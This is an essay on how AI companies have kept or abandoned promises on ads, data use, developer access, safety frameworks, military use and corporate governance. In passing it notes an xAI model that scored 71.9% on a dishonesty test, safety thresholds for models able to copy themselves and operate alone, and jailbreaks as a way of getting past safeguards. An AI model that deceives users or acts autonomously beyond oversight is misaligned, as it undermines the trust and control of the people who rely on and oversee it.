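In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers and product placements that users had not asked for. It can still help people buy things at their request. Hitzig wrote that Anthropic "says it will never run ads on Claude", but the pledge is weaker, because Anthropic left open the possibility of revisiting it.

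Anthropic then made the pledge more embarrassing to break by releasing four commercials that mocked the idea of ads in chatbot conversations and booking two of them for the Super Bowl. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). If Anthropic ever introduces ads, journalists will replay those commercials.

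It is too early to give Anthropic much credit for keeping the pledge. Most of its revenue comes from businesses and developers, and it has far fewer free users to show ads to than OpenAI does. Its data policy is a reason for caution, because Anthropic kept that policy while doing so meant giving up little, then changed it about two years after opening Claude to the public.

### Google and Meta

Google already sold more advertising than almost any other company when it launched its Gemini chatbot, yet it kept ads out of the Gemini app at first. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans to add them. He did not commit to keeping ads out, and the statement applied only to the app. Google was already showing ads in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers questions in conversation.

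Google has long used consumers' Gemini chats to improve its products unless users turn off a setting, and human reviewers read some of the chats. In September 2025 it extended this to a sample of the files, photos and videos users upload. Google announced the change in advance and at about the same time added temporary chats, which it does not use for training. Users who had left the setting on but had been careful about what they typed now had to be careful about what they uploaded too.

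Meta went further in October 2025, when it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The only way to opt out was not to use the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics to target ads. It broke no specific commitment, because it had never promised to keep its assistant separate from its advertising business. A change like this was predictable from WhatsApp's history.

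Meta at first left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which all have stricter privacy laws than the United States. OpenAI also does not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Each company gave people different protection depending on where they lived, which suggests that the law influenced these decisions more than the companies' principles did.

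### How much notice developers received

AI companies regularly retire the models and services that developers build on, so the amount of warning they give matters to developers. OpenAI's worst case was Codex, an early model for writing computer code, unrelated to its later coding agent of the same name. OpenAI had offered Codex free through its API as a trial since August 2021. On 20 March 2023 it told users that access would end three days later. Researchers protested that they would no longer be able to reproduce published experiments, and OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to them through a special programme.

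OpenAI handled the shutdown of the Assistants API much better. It launched the service as a trial in November 2023 to store conversations and files for developers' apps. In August 2025 it gave developers a year's notice that the service would shut down on 26 August 2026, and it had already released a replacement. Developers still had work to do, because OpenAI provided no automatic way to transfer stored conversations. The two cases suggest that OpenAI had learned something between 2023 and 2025. It also had more to lose the second time, because the Assistants API brought in revenue and businesses had built products on it.

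Consumers can get less warning than developers. When GPT-4o vanished from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025, it stayed available through the API.

Anthropic's disputes with developers have been over who may use its models and at what price. Its monthly subscriptions allow heavy use of Claude Code, its coding tool, for much less than the same work would cost through the API. Some rival tools, such as OpenCode, let customers log in with their subscriptions and get the same low price, until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026. In April it also stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, with about a day's notice. Users could continue if they paid separately for their usage.

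Twitter, too, had suddenly enforced old rules against apps that competed with its own. Anthropic's consumer terms already barred automated access without an API key, so the company broke no written promise, but it had tolerated such access long enough for people to depend on it. Unlike Twitter, Anthropic still sold these tools access at its ordinary published prices. The change therefore looks partly like ending a subsidy and partly like favoring Claude Code. The two motives are hard to separate because only users of Anthropic's own tools now get the subsidy.

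### Whether promises to businesses last longer

OpenAI used to train on data that developers sent through its API unless they opted out. On 1 March 2023 it said it would train on this data only if a customer opted in. That promise has lasted more than three and a half years. OpenAI has since offered some developers free usage in return for sharing their data, which is consistent with the promise because developers have to agree first.

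| Company | Consumers' chats | Business customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains by default; users have had an opt-out setting since April 2023 | No training by default since March 2023 |
| Anthropic | Did not train until August 2025; now trains unless the user declines | No training under its commercial terms, which did not change in 2025 |
| Google | Uses chats by default, and a sample of uploads since September 2025 | No training on paid API data; may use data from the free version |
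| Meta | Trains on chats with its assistant, and has used them to target ads since December 2025 | Said in April 2025 that it would not train on data sent through its Llama API |

AI companies' promises to businesses about training have lasted better. The clearest case is Anthropic, which changed its consumer terms and left its business terms alone on the same day. The same managers made both decisions under the same financial pressure, so the difference cannot be explained by their character, but it can be explained by the business customers' needs and bargaining power. A law firm or hospital has its own duties of confidentiality and could not use a service that trained on its files. It also has lawyers and may spend millions of dollars a year, so breaking the promise could cost Anthropic far more than the data was worth.

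The comparison has limits. OpenAI never promised ordinary ChatGPT users that it would not train on their chats, so its consumer practice doesn't break a promise, though it is worse than its business practice. Nearly four years is also not long, given that WhatsApp's promise about advertising was still intact after 11 years.

The advantage also seems to cover data more than access. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, was paying Anthropic for Claude in June 2025 when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. Anthropic's promise not to train on Windsurf's data did not guarantee that Windsurf could keep buying Claude.

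## What AI companies have done with their safety pledges

Safety pledges are harder for outsiders to check than a company's treatment of its customers. Windsurf knew at once when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude, but if a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft, often only its own staff can tell whether it does.

### The White House commitments

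In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guard their models' weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report what their models could and could not do. The commitments were meant to last until laws covered the same issues, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

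Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

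The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored especially low on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could protect its weights well without saying so publicly. It would have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences might help a thief. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and gave credit even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the pledge. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups,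 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 53% is best read as the share of pledges for which an outsider could find any evidence.

Secrecy doesn't explain every low score. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a reward scheme only works if people know about it. Some companies' schemes were narrow. A year after the first commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that such schemes arguably still complied because the commitment was so vaguely worded.

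All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. The study by Wang and colleagues cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

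### The elections accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight pledges, including to detect such content, respond to it and be open with the public about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed what the companies had reported in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, a progress page on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center.

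About 85% of the companies answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other two chances to report. The reports they submitted covered 66% of the eight pledges on average. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

The Brennan Center took the companies' claims at face value, so its review, like the White House study, measures disclosure. But a company's failure to report matters more here than in the White House study, because the companies had promised, among other things, to be open. A signatory that reported nothing fell short on at least that pledge, whatever it was doing about deepfakes, and still got good publicity from signing.

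### Three pledges that were more specific

Vague wording was part of the problem with both sets of commitments, but companies have also abandoned pledges that were much more precise.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never came close to receiving 20%. The public learned of this because people left the company and talked. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the promise, so this was a silent lapse after about ten months. Although the promise gave a specific figure, outsiders could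 not easily check it, because OpenAI had not said how much the team would get each year and they could not see how the company divided up its computers.

xAI set itself a limit that outsiders could check. In August 2025 it published a safety framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She writes for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, and she objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models do. xAI later released another model that scored 49%.

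Google's pledge on weapons lasted much longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out applications for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

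In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work, so keeping the pledge would have meant leaving a growing market to rivals. After two years of layoffs across the industry, Google's employees also had less power to object than in 2018.

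### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The most detailed safety pledge was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

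Anthropic (2023) promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It said in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not excuse the same danger from its own, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

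In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic began loosening the terms well before 2026. In October 2024 it widened the emergency exception. According to Williams and Freund, the change let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the newsletter Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if the company could change it, a spokesperson denied that the policy could be updated at any time and pointed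 to the board's approval process. In May 2025, the same month it put level 3 into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement that the level 3 security standard stop sophisticated insiders.

That last change made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic had to meet it. But the company did meet the rest of the standard, which took work. It built filters that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters cost money to run and sometimes annoy legitimate customers. A policy with no legal force led Anthropic to do something expensive that it might otherwise have put off.

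### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the level 3 protections in the first group. It moved stronger protections, including security good enough to stop most theft by foreign governments, to the second group, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

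Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own model's safety, and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Neither situation includes a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is what people worry about most.

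Anthropic replaced the duty to pause with a promise of more information. It must now publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review the risk reports in some circumstances. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The April changes slightly strengthened oversight, but none of the revisions restored the duty to pause.

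### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had ever forced it to pause.

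The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not impartial, but his account includes several points that are awkward for the company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old policy had started to distort Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

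He also thinks a pause would probably fail to alert the world. Anthropic can no longer show that the risk of its models helping someone make a biological weapon is low, but even an expensive laboratory trial did not produce compelling evidence that the risk is high. He expects AI companies to face this uncertainty for a long time, during which a company that stopped would seem to be raising a false alarm. He believes some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity.

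He also argues that promises get results when they are difficult but achievable. In his experience, staff worked hard on the level 3 filters because that goal was within reach. The higher levels seemed to require protection against the best-resourced governments within about two years, which he considered impossible without something close to a pause, and work on them lost its urgency. He compares following the roadmap to trying to beat a personal best in running rather than the world record.

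These are serious arguments, and the one about distorted judgement is the strongest, because a threshold is of little use if the people measuring it are afraid of the answer. But the company could also solve that problem by letting outsiders do the measuring, and Version 3.0 moves only a little way towards this. The argument about competitors is weaker as an excuse for breaking a promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the emergency exception it wrote then was much narrower than "our rivals are not stopping". Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

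### Who had relied on the pledge

Karnofsky writes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He had always expected the policy to change a great deal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Karnofsky understates what happened, because people acted on the promise and Anthropic benefited when they did. Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, and he doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would.

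He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, adds that staff used the policy to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of the details. But he agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said this deserved criticism.

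In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in these claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans because of it. Asking for specifics is reasonable when the promises were made in private conversations, but it is a less convincing answer to a promise that Anthropic printed in bold and pointed out to the British government. The harm is hard to measure because it is spread among people who took jobs, made investments or held back criticism partly because of the policy, and none of them could easily prove it in court.

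In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would drop such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep paying for a company whose safety rules reduced their returns, so even a company that began with good intentions would have to behave like any other. The prediction was right about the pause, the most expensive part of Anthropic's policy. It was less accurate about the level 3 protections, which Anthropic has kept even though they were also inconvenient. Their reasoning also gave no grounds to expect what Anthropic did two days after it published version 3.0.

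### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first of the leading AI models to run on the military's classified networks. Anthropic let the military use Claude for a wide range of work, including analyzing intelligence and planning operations. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

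Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies permit "any lawful use" of their models. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not be able to dictate what the military did within the law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, the day version 3.0 came out, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon might use emergency powers to compel it, or label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for companies that could let a foreign enemy sabotage military systems.

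Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence but said that today's models were not reliable enough to control them.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them up to six months to do so, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the "lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman admitted the announcement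 had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Anthropic sued on 9 March and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts despite the California ruling.

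Refusing had some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. But Amodei could not have counted on either when he refused, and Hegseth had already told him the penalties. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company keeping a commitment when breaking it would have been safer for the business.

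### Why one pledge held and the other did not

The same Anthropic leaders decided to give up the pause and to defy the Pentagon within a week, so their character or sincerity cannot explain why the two decisions differed.

Kaplan's argument that stopping is pointless when rivals carry on doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its safety pledge but refused the Pentagon. By the same reasoning, the refusal was fairly pointless too, since another supplier was ready the same day. Anthropic could have argued that a careful company should keep working with the military to influence how it used AI. Instead, it refused to do certain things even if other companies would do them. A company can use the competitors argument to excuse dropping almost any safety pledge, so Anthropic's use of it is weak evidence that it had to drop this one.

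The likely cost of keeping each pledge helps explain the difference. The contract was worth at most about 1.5% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time, and even losing the billions it feared losing would not have ended the company. A long pause might have, because customers would have moved to better models and investors would have had little reason to fund Anthropic's next one. Google's pledge fits this explanation less well. Military work was a small part of Google's business in both 2018 and 2025, and the company could have afforded to keep turning some of it down. The bigger change was that its employees could no longer do the company much harm if it dropped the pledge.

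It also matters how clearly a company can tell when its pledge applies. Hegseth wanted a yes or a no by Friday, and a yes would have meant publicly giving in. The old scaling policy depended on Anthropic's own judgement that a model had crossed a threshold, and its tests often could not show whether one had. When the trigger is that uncertain, a company can continue development without deciding to break its pledge. xAI had a clear number and ignored it, so a clear trigger makes a breach easier to see but does not ensure a penalty.

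Finally, in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic was refusing something in the present, while the pause was a promise about what it would do later, in conditions nobody could foresee. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction, saying he has much more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand in future. Even so, Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons may not last as long as its refusal on mass surveillance. It objects to mass surveillance because of people's rights, which better technology will not change, but it objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, a problem it is working to fix in its own models.

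## Whether charters and ownership structures have held

Anthropic's leaders dropped one promise and kept another in the same week, and users had no vote on either decision. A company's charter, the legal document that creates it and sets out its shareholders' rights, can change who has a vote. Charters rarely cover advertising or private chats, but they can determine who elects the directors, whose interests the directors must weigh, who can sue them and who can rewrite the charter.

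In an ordinary American company, most of that power belongs to the shareholders. As Anthropic explained in 2023, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discusses the sale of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

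Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to give up some profit for the public, but does little to make directors do so. Under Delaware law, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Customers cannot sue over the balance. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also end the status, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

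OpenAI started as a charity, which turned out to matter more than anything it later wrote about its mission. A charity has no shareholders, its assets must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they don't.

### OpenAI's charity and its investors

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations by 2019, far too little for the computers it wanted.

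In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles and not a legal charter. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and like-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. No outsider could enforce either statement. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies for its help, and it has never announced that one does.

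OpenAI's nonprofit created a company in 2019 to take investors' money. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and later investors were to have lower caps. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

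The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. No investor had the votes to reverse this, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The board had the legal right to remove Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay without him. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

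In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made billions of dollars of its next investment conditional on a restructuring. But the nonprofit's control was a charitable asset that OpenAI could not simply give away. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could try to block the plan, and former employees and charities urged them to do so. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

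OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
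- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI removed its cap on profits, which had been its most specific promise about money. The change benefited investors from whom OpenAI needed more money. The nonprofit kept control because officials outside the company could enforce that control.

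Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the new arrangement will constrain OpenAI for long. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, that nearly every Foundation director also sits on that board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax their terms if the structure threatened its share sale. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, because the attorneys general still required the Foundation to focus on safety. That seems right, since the mission's wording never gave anyone the power to intervene.

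The safety conditions don't cover advertising or the use of people's chats. OpenAI announced its advertising test less than three months after the restructuring, and the Foundation had little reason to object. If advertising raised the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would have a stake worth about $13 billion more, and it could spend that gain on charity.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI, first in California state court and then in federal court. He argued that they had accepted his money for a charity and then used the charity to enrich themselves and their investors, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company in 2017, had wanted to control it, and was now trying to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI.

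The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. According to Gioino, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors, and neither the verdict nor the testimony proves whether the restructuring was proper.

Musk's failed lawsuit shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company changes in stages. OpenAI took investors in 2019, accepted far more money from Microsoft in 2023 and removed the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue. Musk missed it even though he could afford years of litigation. The attorneys general, who negotiated before the restructuring took effect, got more than he did.

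### How Anthropic divided control

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. It has reworded its public purpose once, according to charter documents that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained (Willison, 2026). The 2021 version refers to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions to humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic didn't think this status was enough, because it lets directors consider the public's interests but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special Class T shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, who would make up a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic called the trust an experiment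 and included a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The size of the supermajority required would rise as the trust gained power.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an early version of the charter that tied one milestone to the board determining that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. On 14 April 2026, it announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked himself whether the trust really elected the majority that Anthropic had promised and answered "Kinda".

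The majority then lasted about a month. Jay Kreps left the board in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post (loops, 2026). Nobody took power away from the trust, which still had the right to four of the seven seats. But it was filling only three, so its directors held half of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break ties.

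The trustees have changed too, and only one of the original five still serves, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The first group included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Shah's current colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government. One seat is empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

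In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would receive extra votes for the first time. Anthropic confirmed this when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
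| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

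The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and without the Class F share they would lose the votes attached to the shares they give away. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

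On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each for the new shares, which began trading on Nasdaq. When the offering closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers and other partners bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters.

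Anthropic's listing gave more shareholders standing to sue. While the company was private, a shareholder had to own 2% of it, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, to challenge how the directors balanced profit and public benefit. At $83 a share, someone with about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, can now bring the same claim, though the directors still have broad defenses.

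### Who would win if the trust and the founders disagreed

The trust has less control over Anthropic's board than the share count and news reports often suggest. The trust alone elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three in a general vote, which the founders decide with their 50.1%. Ortutay explains that the trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. This is consistent with the filing, which says only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

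Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is due to sit on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help veto the trust's choice of the seventh director.

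If the trust wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders wanted to keep him, the trust would need four votes. It could replace its own three directors until they agreed, but it would also need the vote of the seventh director, whom neither side could easily remove. If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would split three to three and Amodei would stay. The founders could prolong the vacancy by having the committee refuse each nominee. Before the listing, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule carried over, the founders would win most other disputes while the seat was empty.

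Even if the trust won the vote, Anthropic's founders could threaten to leave with much of the staff. The company's directors would know that OpenAI reinstated Altman in 2023 after most of its employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

If the founders wanted to put advertising in Claude, they might not need a board vote. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could object in private or replace three directors afterwards. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events, and wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Safety is the trust's main concern, but the trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause dangerous development. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, the same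 month that the trust gained the right to fill four board seats.

The hardest case to settle is an attempt to weaken the trust itself. In June, before the filing, Gioino reported Fried's view that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. Fried approved of this "kill switch" because it would keep trustees from going too far. The founders' share of the vote has probably changed who controls the kill switch. If it counts general votes, public investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, because they have less than half of those votes. The founders also hold about a seventh of the Class A shares, which brings their total to about 57% of the general vote.

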